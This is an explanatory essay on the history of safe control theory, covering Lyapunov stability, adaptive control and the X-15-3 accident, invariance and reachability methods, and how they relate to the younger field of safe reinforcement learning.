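# Safe control before safe reinforcement learning, and why the newer field is called young

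## What are safe control and safe reinforcement learning, and who says the second is young?

Safe control is the part of control theory that keeps a machine or process out of states it must never enter. For example, it keeps a reactor below its pressure limit or a robot arm away from the person beside it. Its methods usually start from a mathematical model of the system. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trying actions and collecting a numerical reward. Safe RL is the attempt to do this under safety constraints. The two fields work on much the same problem, but in the abstract of a widely cited review, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) wrote that "safety control has a long history", whereas "the study of safe RL algorithms is still in the early stages". The journal version (Gu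 and colleagues, 2024) has "safe control" instead of "safety control", but the sentence is otherwise unchanged.

The body of the review covers only the younger field. It groups some twenty years of research under five questions, which Gu and colleagues abbreviate to "2H3W": how to find a safe policy, how much training data that takes, what applications exist so far, which benchmarks can test the algorithms fairly, and what challenges remain. Control theory appears mainly as a source of tools. Gu and colleagues mention, for instance, that Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controlled system settles down, are more than a hundred years old. They do not say when safe control began, what it achieved, or by what measure RL lags behind it.

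So the paper asserts the first half of the contrast without support, but it gives some support for the second. It says there is "a long way to go toward real-world applications" and lists several algorithms that nobody has shown to converge at a known rate. Yet it also credits safe RL with "a wealth of well-understood methods and algorithms", which seems inconsistent with a field in its early stages, unless "early" refers to something other than how many methods exist.

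Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) had already drawn a similar contrast in *Safe Learning in Robotics*. They wrote that safe decision making under uncertainty has a long history in control theory, and they sketched the older methods. They also reported that the newer field's literature had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand in the few years since its previous review. That growth is good evidence that the field is recent, though no longer small.

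### States, inputs and feedback

As an example, a car is driving straight at a wall, at distance p from it and speed v. These two numbers are the car's state, the quantities that describe the system at one moment well enough to predict what comes next. The control input is whatever the driver or the computer can set at each moment, here the brake and the accelerator. RL researchers call it the action.

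A dynamics model describes how the state changes under a given input. If the car brakes with deceleration b, then over a short time step Δt its model is roughly

new p = p − v·Δt  
new v = v − b·Δt

A disturbance is anything that affects the car but that the driver did not choose, such as wind, a slope or a wet patch. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where the next state depends on the present state x, the input u and the disturbance w.

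A controller is a rule that turns the state into an input. In RL it is called a policy. In open-loop control, the inputs are worked out in advance, like a braking schedule, and carried out without checking the state. If the road is slicker than expected, the schedule is wrong and nothing corrects it. Under feedback, or closed-loop control, the controller measures the state again at every step and sets the input accordingly. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains that keeping a system near a target state often takes feedback.

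### Learning by trial and error

A control engineer traditionally designs the controller from the model and then proves things about the result. An RL program often starts without a model. It applies an action and observes the next state together with a reward, a number that scores the step. After many such steps it adjusts the policy so as to collect more reward in the long run. (Control texts mostly minimise a penalty where RL maximises a reward, and the difference is one of sign.)

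Vernade and colleagues trace the adjustment back to dynamic programming, which alternates between two operations. Policy evaluation calculates how much reward will follow each action in each state if the current policy is used afterwards. Policy improvement then changes the policy to choose the highest-value action in each state. Given a model and a modest number of states, a computer can do both exactly. Without a model, it has to learn the values from experience, which it gets through trials.

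Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate the process on a standard exercise, in which the program must swing up and balance a pole hinged to a cart on a track. The program can push left, push right or do nothing. The reward is highest when the pole is upright and turning slowly and the cart is near the middle, and a trial ends if the cart leaves its permitted stretch of track. The trained policy swings the pole up quickly and keeps it there. During training, however, the program sometimes picks a random action, because otherwise it might never find a better one, and its performance fluctuates and sometimes gets worse. A bad trial in a simulator uses a little computing time, but on real hardware it can break the machine. In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free RL as "none intrinsic".

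*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning (RL) as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Subtracting points for every crash may not be enough, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three reasons: a violation can be rare but catastrophic, it can be unacceptable even in training, and it may not translate into a smooth penalty. Many safe RL algorithms therefore keep a separate signal, called the cost, which records unsafe events and has its own limit.

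### A car and a wall

Suppose the car can brake at no more than 5 m/s². It needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s, so at 20 m/s it needs 40 m. The car fails if it reaches the wall while still moving, and the states in which this has happened form the failure set.

If the car is 30 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, it hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. From 50 m at the same initial speed, it can stop with 10 m to spare, so the driver can wait up to half a second before braking fully.

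A system that is outside the failure set now may therefore be unable to stay outside it, and safe control is concerned with staying outside for ever. The car's safe set consists of the states in which p is at least v²/10, because from each of them some controller can keep the car from ever crashing. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, warn against confusing a safe set with the set of all states that are not yet failures. Their example is a drone that has not collided with anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The car's safe set can be found with one line of algebra, but for most systems finding the safe set is a mathematical problem in its own right.

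Stability is different from safety. A system is stable if it stays near, or returns to, a desired state. A cruise control that restores 20 m/s after every gust and hill makes the car's speed stable, but the car still drives into the wall. A parking controller that aims to stop 5 m short of the wall but would overshoot by 6 m before settling also hits it, even if a proof that ignores the wall shows that the controller converges. Conversely, a car that wanders far from the wall without ever settling is safe but not stable. Hsu and colleagues state the general point that neither property is sufficient for the other.

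A stability proof often identifies a region around the target that the system never leaves once inside. If that region doesn't overlap the failure set, it is a safe set, and engineers often use stability tools to find such sets.

A system can be safe without being useful, as a parked car is. Hsu and colleagues observe that it is usually easy to find some safe set, but hard to find one large enough to be useful. They recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

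### How strict the constraint is, and when it starts

The 10 m to spare depends on the brakes. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the margin is gone. Definitions of safety differ in how they treat such uncertainty:

- A hard constraint requires that the car never hit the wall, whatever the disturbance does within stated limits.
- A probabilistic constraint requires that the car avoid the wall with at least a chosen probability, say 99.9%.
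- An average constraint requires only that the expected cost, for example the mean number of collisions per journey, stay under a budget.

Brunke and colleagues rank the three in this order and place the average constraint in their lowest class, for methods that only encourage safe behaviour. Much of safe RL is based on this constraint, under the name of the constrained Markov decision process. How much the ranking matters depends on the machine. Hsu and colleagues find a small chance of failure tolerable in a robot vacuum cleaner but not in driving, partly because extreme events are so rare that a statistical assessment can miss them.

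The constraint can apply only to the finished controller, which must keep the car off the wall once training is over, or it can also apply during learning, so that the car must keep off the wall in every practice run.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts algorithms by type of constraint and notes which have a theoretical safety guarantee. Of the eighteen that learn by live interaction under the usual limit on expected total cost, twelve have no guarantee, five have one that holds only after the algorithm has converged, and one has a guarantee that also covers training. Of the eight that must respect a fixed limit at every step with probability one, seven have guarantees for both training and the finished policy. The table is a selection of representative work, not a complete list, but it shows that algorithms labeled "safe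 RL" differ widely in what they guarantee, and that the most popular formulation has the weakest guarantees.

### What "early stage" could mean

"A long history" refers to a field's age, but "the early stages" may refer to its maturity, and an old field can be immature. Gu and colleagues do not define "the early stages." The phrase has at least five possible meanings, and evidence for one may not support another.

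If "young" means "recent", it fits only part of the field. The review covers work going back two decades. Gu and colleagues describe two areas as relatively new: deep safe RL, which uses neural networks for problems with many continuous variables, and safe learning for several agents at once.

The phrase could also mean that the field is unproven in theory, with few guarantees or with guarantees that hold only under strong assumptions. Some of the missing guarantees may be impossible to obtain. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method with hard guarantees, tested on a unicycle model and a quadrotor performing a loop, but the method needs either an analytic dynamics model or a differentiable simulator. The paper defends this requirement by arguing that formal guarantees are "generally impossible" without prior knowledge of the dynamics. If this is right,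 the lack of guarantees for controllers without such knowledge doesn't show that the field is young, because more years of research would not supply them.

Or the algorithms may still do poorly in tests, either breaking their constraints or giving up most of the reward to keep them. Judging this takes suitable benchmarks. Schoellig and colleagues, looking back over ten years of learning-based control, still ask for benchmarks that compare safety, robustness, data needs and required prior knowledge alongside task performance.

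Finally, safe RL may be little used, or it may lack standards for approving a learned controller. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a paper on industrial process control, says deployment there "remains rare because certification is missing". The paper proposes its own certification method, so this explanation is not disinterested, but Gu and colleagues also knew of no industrial standard for deploying RL. Little use and missing standards are still separate problems, because a firm can run a learned controller for years without a standard to judge it by, and a standard can exist before any product meets it.

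## How did control theory keep machines stable, and what did self-adjusting controllers teach it?

Much of the long history that Gu and colleagues credit to safe control is about stability. Mid-twentieth-century engineers had no general way to compute a safe set, but they had good tools for showing that a controlled machine would settle down. A growing oscillation is often the main danger, because it can break an aircraft. So classical control mostly pursued safety indirectly, by making the system stable and leaving some room for the model to be wrong.

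### An energy that only falls

The central idea comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who showed in 1892 that a system is stable at the desired state if some quantity is zero there, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every motion of the system. This quantity, called a Lyapunov function, works like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which runs down until the pendulum hangs still.

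Let e be the amount by which a car's speed differs from the 20 m/s that its driver has set, and suppose the cruise control corrects the error in proportion to its size:

de/dt = −k·e, with k greater than zero

If V = e², then dV/dt = 2e·de/dt = −2k·e². With k positive, this is negative unless e is zero, so V falls toward zero and the error shrinks with it. The same argument works for systems whose equations, unlike this one, nobody can solve. It needs only the sign of k, not its value, which helps when engineers know the car only roughly.

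Because V cannot rise, the proof also gives a region that the system never leaves. A car that starts within 3 m/s of its target speed stays within 3 m/s of it. A disturbance weakens this result. If wind and hills add a term of size up to D to the equation, V is guaranteed to fall only while the error is larger than D/k, so the speed ends up in a band around the target. A higher gain k makes the band narrower.

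### Margins, and a design method without any

High gain is risky because real loops contain delays. Suppose the cruise control acts on a speed measured half a second ago, with k at 1 per second. The loop stays stable until k reaches about 3.1 per second. Above that, corrections come so late that each overshoots by more than the last, and the oscillation grows. The factor of 3.1 is the loop's gain margin. If k stays at 1, the delay can grow from half a second to almost 1.6 seconds. Engineers usually express this extra delay as an angle called the phase margin, the further part of a cycle by which the signal can lag before the loop becomes unstable. Here it is about 61 degrees. Both margins measure how far the real machine can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable.

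In the 1960s control theorists developed methods that compute the best controller for a given model, once the designer has specified how heavily to penalize errors and control effort. When the controller can measure the whole state, the standard method (the linear-quadratic regulator) has generous stability margins, so the system stays stable even if the gain halves or rises without limit. When the sensors are noisy or incomplete, the controller has to estimate the state, and the combined method is called LQG. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, published by John Doyle in 1978, showed that LQG has no guaranteed margins.

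Doyle's counterexample has two state variables and two settings, one for the penalty on errors and one for the strength of the noise. The controller is optimal for the model, but with both settings at 60, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is just over 1% stronger than the model assumes. Higher settings can make this tolerance arbitrarily small.

In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers in Tampa, Gunter Stein (1989) of Honeywell and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) complained about theory that loses sight of such things. The printed version (Stein, 2003) discusses a short theorem about unstable systems and two accidents in systems to which it applies: the Chernobyl reactor in April 1986, and a prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter, which crashed on landing in February 1989. Stein held that some responsibility for both could be traced to control systems.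 In the lecture he treated "unstable" and "dangerous" as synonyms, though he admitted that this does not cover everything.

The lecture centers on a conservation law that Hendrik Bode had found decades earlier. Feedback multiplies a disturbance at each frequency by a factor S, which is below 1 where feedback shrinks the disturbance and above 1 where it magnifies it. If the uncontrolled machine is stable, the logarithm of S, summed over all frequencies, is zero, so shrinking disturbances at some frequencies means magnifying them at others. If the machine is unstable, the sum is positive, and it is larger the faster the machine diverges without control.

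Stein illustrated this with a broomstick balanced on the hand. A short stick falls faster than a long one, and a person can correct only up to about two movements a second. By his formula, the smallest amplification a person can achieve across that range is about 2.2 for a one-metre stick and about 12 for a ten-centimetre one. At 12, the slightest imperfection makes the loop unstable, which is why nobody can balance a pencil on a fingertip. The law applies to every controller, "no matter how it was designed", so better optimisation can't get around it, and presumably more training data can't either.

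### Controllers that adjust themselves

A stability margin covers only a limited error in the model, and the error for fast aircraft in the 1950s exceeded that limit. A tail surface that turns an aircraft sharply in dense air has almost no effect at the edge of space. Engineers can store a different gain for each flight condition, or they can let the controller adjust its own gain based on its performance. The second approach, called adaptive control, produced the first controllers that learned in operation.

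Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace its basic mechanism to work by Whitaker and colleagues in 1958. The MIT rule, as engineers came to call it, is

dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is the parameter to adjust, k sets the speed of adaptation, and e is the difference between the machine's output and that of a reference model that behaves as the designer wants. The right-hand side moves θ in the direction that reduces e²/2, so the rule is gradient descent carried out while the machine runs.

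Suppose a machine responds to a command r with the output b·θ·r, where the size of b is unknown, and the designer wants the output to equal r. The rule correctly moves θ towards 1/b, but the speed of adaptation grows with the square of the command, so tripling the command makes adaptation nine times as fast. This would be harmless if the machine responded instantly, but a real machine lags, so fast adaptation overshoots for the same reason as the cruise control with too much gain. The rule sets no limit on k to prevent this. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that engineers soon found the rule could cause instability when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter was long enough.

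The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied a different problem in 1960. A control input steers a system but also reveals something about it. A driver on an unfamiliar wet road, for example, can tap the brakes lightly to learn how much grip there is before needing to stop in earnest. In Feldbaum's dual control, the controller chooses inputs that combine such probing with caution. Too much probing disturbs the system, but a controller that probes too little may never learn enough to control it well. Annaswamy and Fradkov call the right mix "the grand goal of the field", and note that the same conflict is known in machine learning as exploration versus exploitation. An exact solution is rarely computable, because the controller would have to account for everything it might learn later.

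### The loss of the X-15-3

The best-known early adaptive controller was the MH-96, built by Minneapolis-Honeywell and flown on the third of the three X-15 rocket aircraft. It did not use the MIT rule. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability. A filter isolated this oscillation, and the system lowered the gain when the amplitude passed a preset level. As the air thinned and the tail surfaces became less effective, the gain rose to compensate. The controller deliberately kept its gain margin near zero so that it always had the highest usable gain.

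The X-15's self-adjusting controller worked well for years. It first flew in December 1961 and made 65 flights, reaching up to 354,200 feet. Its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data. In a simulator, it let pilots fly versions of the X-15 that were impossible to control without it. NASA found it clearly better during re-entry than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s, though pilots rated the two kinds about the same in denser air.

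The controller was vulnerable because it used the amplitude of one oscillation to measure closeness to instability. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements contain the same frequencies, so they could lower the gain unnecessarily. Very large signals saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, causing the gain to climb past the critical value. NASA describes two flights on which saturation left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

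On 15 November 1967, the gain was too high at some points in a flight and too low at others. Major Michael Adams was flying the aircraft to a planned height of 250,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) puts the launch at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc and sent electrical noise through the aircraft. The off-the-shelf motor had flown without trouble at lower altitudes, according to NASA (2015).

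Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970), worked out from the flight record that the noise repeatedly drove the controller's gains below the critical level. This mattered because small rockets steered the X-15 above the atmosphere, and the system armed them when the average gain passed 90% and disarmed them when it fell below 60%. In dense air the low gain would hardly have mattered, but on this flight it kept the automatic rockets off for most of the time when Adams needed them, and nothing in the cockpit showed that they were off.

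The nose drifted slowly to the right. At 10:33:05 Adams switched to manual control of the rockets. His main attitude instrument was in a mode that pilots seldom used, and he apparently misread it and pushed the nose further to the right. Twenty seconds later ground control told him that he was a little high but in "real good shape". As he descended through 240,000 feet, the aircraft was pointing at right angles to its path and entered a spin, which he reported at 10:34:01.

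The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, diving upside down. By then the violent rotation and Adams's large commands had kept the gain changer from detecting the oscillation, and all the gains were at their maximum. They should have come down as the air thickened, but they did not. At 10:34:37 the system went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and the tail surfaces swung back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The same surfaces control pitch and roll, so Adams lost control of both. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up, and he was killed.

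Adaptation seems to deserve some of the blame for the accident, though not all of it. Barshi and colleagues also list an untested experiment, an ambiguous display and a ground crew that could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it. They think the limit cycle would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched the MH-96 off when he took manual control, as the procedure required. But they attribute the loads that destroyed the aircraft to the oscillation that the MH-96 induced. Thompson and Welsh add that faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final failure, but they write that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", since it was supposed to work in spite of such practical compromises. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was as of 2014 the only aerospace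 accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control, though few such vehicles had flown.

Engineers in the 1960s could already predict limit cycles with describing-function analysis, which replaces a nonlinear part, such as an actuator with a top speed, with a gain that depends on the size of the oscillation. NASA's investigators later used this method to explain the oscillation, and one of them, Jeb Orr, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found this case.

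### Proofs of stability, then proofs that survive a wrong model

The MIT rule and the MH-96 had no proof of stability behind them. The remedy was to start from a Lyapunov function and derive the adaptation rule from it. Take a system

dx/dt = a·x + u

where nobody knows a, which may be positive, so that x grows when left alone. The controller applies u = −θ·x with an adjustable gain θ. Any fixed gain larger than a would do. Call one such gain θ\*, equal to a + c for some positive c. The engineer doesn't know θ\*, but can still use it in a proof. Let

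V = x² + (θ − θ\*)²/γ

with γ any positive number. Working out dV/dt gives −2c·x² plus a term that contains the unknown θ − θ\*. If the gain follows the rule

dθ/dt = γ·x²

that unknown term cancels and only −2c·x² remains. V cannot rise, and x goes to zero whatever the value of a. The gain θ need not arrive at θ\*. The controller learns enough to do its job, which may be less than the truth about the system.

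This rule can only raise the gain θ, because x² is never negative. A small persistent disturbance keeps x from staying at zero, so θ keeps rising indefinitely. The model is stable at any gain above a, but a real machine has delays and a finite gain margin. Eventually θ exceeds that margin and the machine becomes unstable.

Charles Rohrs and colleagues, Stein among them, showed in 1982 that the adaptive laws of the day did fail in this way. These laws were designed for a machine with a single slow response, but the simulated machine also had a faster one, roughly fifteen times as quick, that the designer had left out of the model. With a fixed gain, the loop stays stable up to a gain of about 17. With adaptive gains, a persistent sine wave at the frequency where the machine's response lags by half a cycle made the gains drift until the loop became unstable. The stability proofs were correct,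 but they assumed that the model had the right form and only its parameter values were unknown. Annaswamy and Fradkov conclude that neither the gradient rules nor the Lyapunov-based ones were adequate against disturbances and unmodelled dynamics.

Repairs followed within a few years. Some designers stopped adaptation whenever the error was no larger than the expected noise. Others capped the parameters, or added a leak that pulls them back towards a preset value. Still others left the adaptation law alone and required commands varied enough to keep revealing the parameters, which is close to Feldbaum's probing. In general, these repairs guarantee only that the error stays within a band, not that it vanishes, but the guarantee holds under more conditions. They also have side effects. For instance, when nothing is happening, a leak slowly removes gain that an unstable machine needs.

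The MH-96 flew on the X-15 three years after the MIT rule, and the aircraft crashed almost six years after that. Work on Lyapunov-based rules had begun by the mid-1960s, so it was not simply a response to the crash, but Annaswamy and Fradkov date the general stability framework to the 1970s and the robustness framework to the 1980s. Rohrs's counterexample came 24 years after the MIT rule and 15 years after the accident. When adaptive control was twenty years old, about the age of safe RL in the review by Gu and colleagues, a small unmodelled effect could still destabilise controllers that had stability proofs, and adaptive controllers had already flown on piloted aircraft for years.

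### Would a modern adaptive controller have saved the aircraft?

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of its MH-96 adaptive controller. They cut the effectiveness of the right tail surface by 80% at 80 seconds into the flight. The aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, departed from its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. The adaptive system also showed a limit cycle.

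Then they replaced the MH-96 with a modern design. It adds an adaptive part, with a Lyapunov-based rule and capped parameters, to conventional optimal controllers for ten points along the flight path. It also calculates how much of the error comes from a control surface reaching its limit, and does not adapt to that part of the error. With the same fault, this controller completed the flight, although the damaged surface had only as much effect as a healthy one limited to 6 degrees of movement instead of 30. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) return to the question with a similar design in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*.

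The 2008 paper draws too strong a conclusion from its simulation when it says that modern controllers would have made every one of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe. It assumes that the electrical fault could have caused the 80% loss, whereas Thompson and Welsh found disturbed gains and disarmed rockets. Dydek and colleagues state that recorded data from the flight are not available, but the 1970 paper includes a time history of it. Their simulated aircraft has an engine, tail surfaces and a rudder, but no steering rockets. The 2008 paper limits how far the surfaces can move but gives no limit on how fast, which was the limit that mattered in the final dive. An automatic path-follower replaces Adams, and the simulation reproduces neither his excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre nor the recovery from the spin.

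The new controller also had an advantage because its equations treat a loss of effectiveness, the fault introduced in the simulation, as an unknown to adapt to. The comparison still shows that a Lyapunov-based design can handle a sudden fault of a foreseen kind that the older method cannot. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data to explain the loss by interactions between the electrical power, the instruments, the controls and the pilot. A better adaptation rule would have addressed only part of the problem.

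### Neural networks in flight

NASA tried learning controllers again, this time with neural networks. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that NASA and Boeing ran on a modified F-15B from 1999 to 2009. In the first flights, networks trained beforehand estimated how the aircraft responds to its controls. From 2003 the networks updated these estimates in flight, but the flight controls did not make full use of the updates, so this did not count as adaptive control.

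Between 2006 and 2008, a network that kept learning in flight helped fly the aircraft while the team simulated structural damage and faults in the control surfaces. The network improved pitch control under structural damage. Under surface faults, the results ranged from slightly better pitch control to occasional roll oscillations caused by the pilot and the system interacting. The engineers then changed the network's inputs, made its weights decay and stopped it from adapting to small errors. The last two changes closely resemble the fixes from the 1980s. Results had improved markedly by 2009, but Emami and colleagues also report that the programme exposed unpredictable behaviour during unexpected faults, and that NASA's next project looked for simpler adaptive designs that engineers could verify.

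Part of the difficulty was that engineers had certified aircraft by gain and phase margins for decades, but had no equivalent for an adaptive controller during the manoeuvres in which it adapts. Dydek (2007) points out in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* that these margins apply only to linear controllers, and that a controller is not linear while its parameters are changing. Dydek proposed substitutes and calculated them numerically.

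NASA chose a more modest form of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket. A conventional fixed-gain controller flies the rocket, and an adaptive part raises the controller's response when the tracking error is too large and lowers it when unwanted oscillation appears. NASA describes the algorithm as simple and predictable, "with direct ties to classical stability margins". In 2013, 46 years after the loss of the X-15-3, an F/A-18 flew more than a hundred rocket-like trajectories to test it.

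## How did staying out of danger become a mathematical problem?

Stability margins don't depend on where the obstacles are. To prove that a car never hits a wall, engineers use a different property, called invariance. A set of states is invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. An invariant set that contains no failure states is called a safe set.

### A test at the boundary

Nobody can follow every possible journey for all time. Mitio Nagumo, a mathematician at the Imperial University in Osaka, found a way round this during the Second World War. The theorem of Nagumo (1942) needs a check only at the edge of the set, and nobody has to solve the equations of motion. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give it in modern form. Take a system that moves according to dx/dt = f(x), and a smooth function h that is zero or positive on a set C and negative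 outside it. Provided that the gradient of h is not zero anywhere on the boundary,

C is invariant if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state where h = 0.

The reason is that a continuous motion can leave C only by crossing its boundary, so what happens in the interior doesn't matter. At each boundary state the system has one velocity, which we can draw as an arrow. If every arrow points inward or along the edge, the system cannot get out, but if even one points outward, a system that starts there leaves at once.

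For the car approaching a wall, take h = p − v²/10, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Under full braking, p falls at the rate v and v falls by 5 m/s every second, so

dh/dt = −v + (v/5)·5 = 0.

The arrow runs along the boundary, so the set is invariant. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the same calculation gives −0.2v, so the arrow points outward and the set is no longer invariant.

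The condition on the gradient is easy to overlook, but without it the test can pass a system that leaves C. Suppose C is the set where x is at least zero, and x falls steadily at a rate of 1, so the system leaves C. With h = x, dh/dt is −1, and the system correctly fails the test. With h = x³, which describes the same set, dh/dt is −3x², which is zero at the boundary, so the system would wrongly pass.

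Lyapunov functions can also prove that a set is invariant, but Ames and colleagues consider them too strict for this purpose because they make every smaller level set invariant as well. In the car example, a rule that h must never fall would require full braking from the moment the car moves, however far away the wall is. Nagumo's condition doesn't restrict the driver until the margin is gone.

The theorem spread slowly. The mathematicians Jean-Michel Bony and Haïm Brezis each rediscovered it around 1970, and Ames and colleagues think the inventors of barrier certificates, a tool for proving that a system avoids unsafe states, did so again in the 2000s. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that engineers had a working method in 1942.

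### Bad things that never happen, good things that must

Computer scientists arrived at invariance in a different way. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished a program's safety properties, which require that something never happen, from its liveness properties, which require that something eventually happen.

In one of Lamport's examples, one program puts messages into a buffer with room for b messages, and another takes them out. The programs run at their own speeds, so their steps can interleave in too many ways to test them all. Lamport attached a statement to each arrow of the two flowcharts, then checked that the statements hold at the start and that, if they hold now, they still hold after any single step by either program. It follows that the buffer never holds fewer than zero messages or more than b. This is an invariance proof for a system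 that moves in steps. Since such a system can jump over a boundary, the check has to cover every state in the set, not only those at the edge.

In a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport credited the idea of invariance to a 1975 paper by Ed Ashcroft. The words "safety" and "liveness" came from Petri nets, a type of diagram for concurrent processes, where they have other meanings.

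The safety proof holds even if one of the two programs never runs again. The buffer doesn't overflow, but no messages get through, so a proof of liveness has to rule out this case.

Ames and colleagues apply the distinction to control, where convergence to a target is a liveness property and invariance is a safety property. They write that "safety has received much less attention in control theory than liveness". They had a reason to stress the gap, since they were introducing a safety tool of their own, but the earlier history supports their claim. Lyapunov's theorem and the proofs for adaptive controllers were mainly about convergence.

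### Choosing an input against the worst disturbance

Nagumo's theorem and Lamport's proof apply to systems whose rules of motion are fixed. But a control engineer has to choose the input, and needs to know which states allow some controller to keep the system inside the set. Control theorists call a set controlled invariant if some controller can keep the system inside it from every state in the set. The car's safe set is controlled invariant, although a careless driver can leave it.

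Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, added disturbances to the problem. They assumed only that each disturbance lies within a known bound, and required the controller to succeed against the worst combination. The usual approach at the time treated disturbances as random and minimised the average error. Bertsekas and Rhodes cast "Nature" as an adversary that responds to every input with the most harmful disturbance. The controller had to keep the state inside a target tube, a sequence of permitted regions, one for each time step. They expected uses in chemical process control and spacecraft re-entry, and the US Air Force and NASA paid for part of the work.

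Bertsekas and Rhodes's solution works backwards from the last time step. It first shrinks the permitted region to leave room for the worst disturbance. Then it finds all the states from which some input leads into the shrunken region, and discards those outside the region permitted one step earlier. The remaining states become the target for the step before. Bertsekas and Rhodes proved that a controller that can measure the state exactly can succeed if and only if the initial state is in the final set.

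As an example, suppose that the temperature of a chemical reaction must stay within 4 degrees of a set value. Any deviation x doubles every minute if nobody corrects it. Heating or cooling can add or remove up to 3 degrees a minute, and disturbances can do the same with up to 1 degree:

new x = 2x + u + w, with u between −3 and 3 and w between −1 and 1

To keep x within 4 degrees after a minute whatever w is, the controller must bring 2x + u within 3 degrees, which is possible only if x is within 3 degrees now. To keep x within 4 degrees for two minutes, it must start within 2.5 degrees, and for three minutes, within 2.25. As the time increases, this starting range shrinks towards 2 degrees but never reaches it. A reaction that starts at 2.1 degrees is well within the permitted 4, but the worst disturbances drive it out in five minutes, whatever the controller does.

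Bertsekas treated the case without a final time in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*. In *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, Rungger and Tabuada (2016) explain that the sets in this iteration approach the largest safe set, but if the calculation stops early, the last set is generally not invariant. In the example, every limit in the sequence is slightly above 2 degrees and therefore unsafe in the long run. Rungger and Tabuada describe the exact computation as an open problem for most kinds of constraint, even for linear systems.

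One of their remedies is to run the calculation with a slightly exaggerated disturbance. If w can reach 1.1 degrees instead of 1, the limit drops to about 1.97 degrees after five rounds, and the stopping test is satisfied. This smaller set is invariant under the real disturbance, and the engineer gives up only 0.03 degrees.

Researchers are still working on the same iteration. In *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, Wang and Axehill (2026) consider linear systems without a free input, in which both the disturbance and the model's coefficients are uncertain. They show that three versions of the iteration from different parts of the literature produce the same sets but require different amounts of computation. This line of work is 55 years old and still has open problems, so having open problems is not a sign that a field is young.

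Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory dealt with the choice of input in continuous time. Its boundary condition resembles Nagumo's, but the system has several possible velocities at each boundary state, and only one of them has to point inward or along the edge. The theory also covers sets with corners, where no single tangent exists. Tubes and targets reappear in the title of Aubin's 1987 working paper, *Viability Tubes and the Target Problem*. By 1999, the literature was large enough for Blanchini's survey, *Set invariance in control*, to list 178 references.

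The largest set in which a controller can keep a system has many names. Viability theorists call it the viability kernel. Rungger and Tabuada list "infinite reachable set", "discriminating kernel" and "maximal robust controlled invariant set". Hsu and colleagues call it the maximal safe set and complain that such differences in vocabulary have led researchers to reinvent each other's ideas.

### From pursuit games to a safety value

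Rufus Isaacs had already studied such contests at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in the 1950s and 1960s. He founded the theory of differential games, in which two players with opposite aims steer a system that moves continuously. In the standard example, a pursuer tries to catch an evader. One of Isaacs's colleagues at RAND was Richard Bellman, whose dynamic programming is also the basis of reinforcement learning.

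Isaacs distinguished between games of kind, which one side wins, and games of degree, which end in a score. Hsu and colleagues recount how a game of kind can become a game of degree. In a pursuit game, the score can be the closest distance the two players ever reach, which the pursuer tries to minimise and the evader tries to maximise. The evader escapes if this distance stays above the capture radius, and the best strategies for the distance are also best for the original contest. Distance is more useful than a win or a loss because it varies smoothly and shows how close a near miss was.

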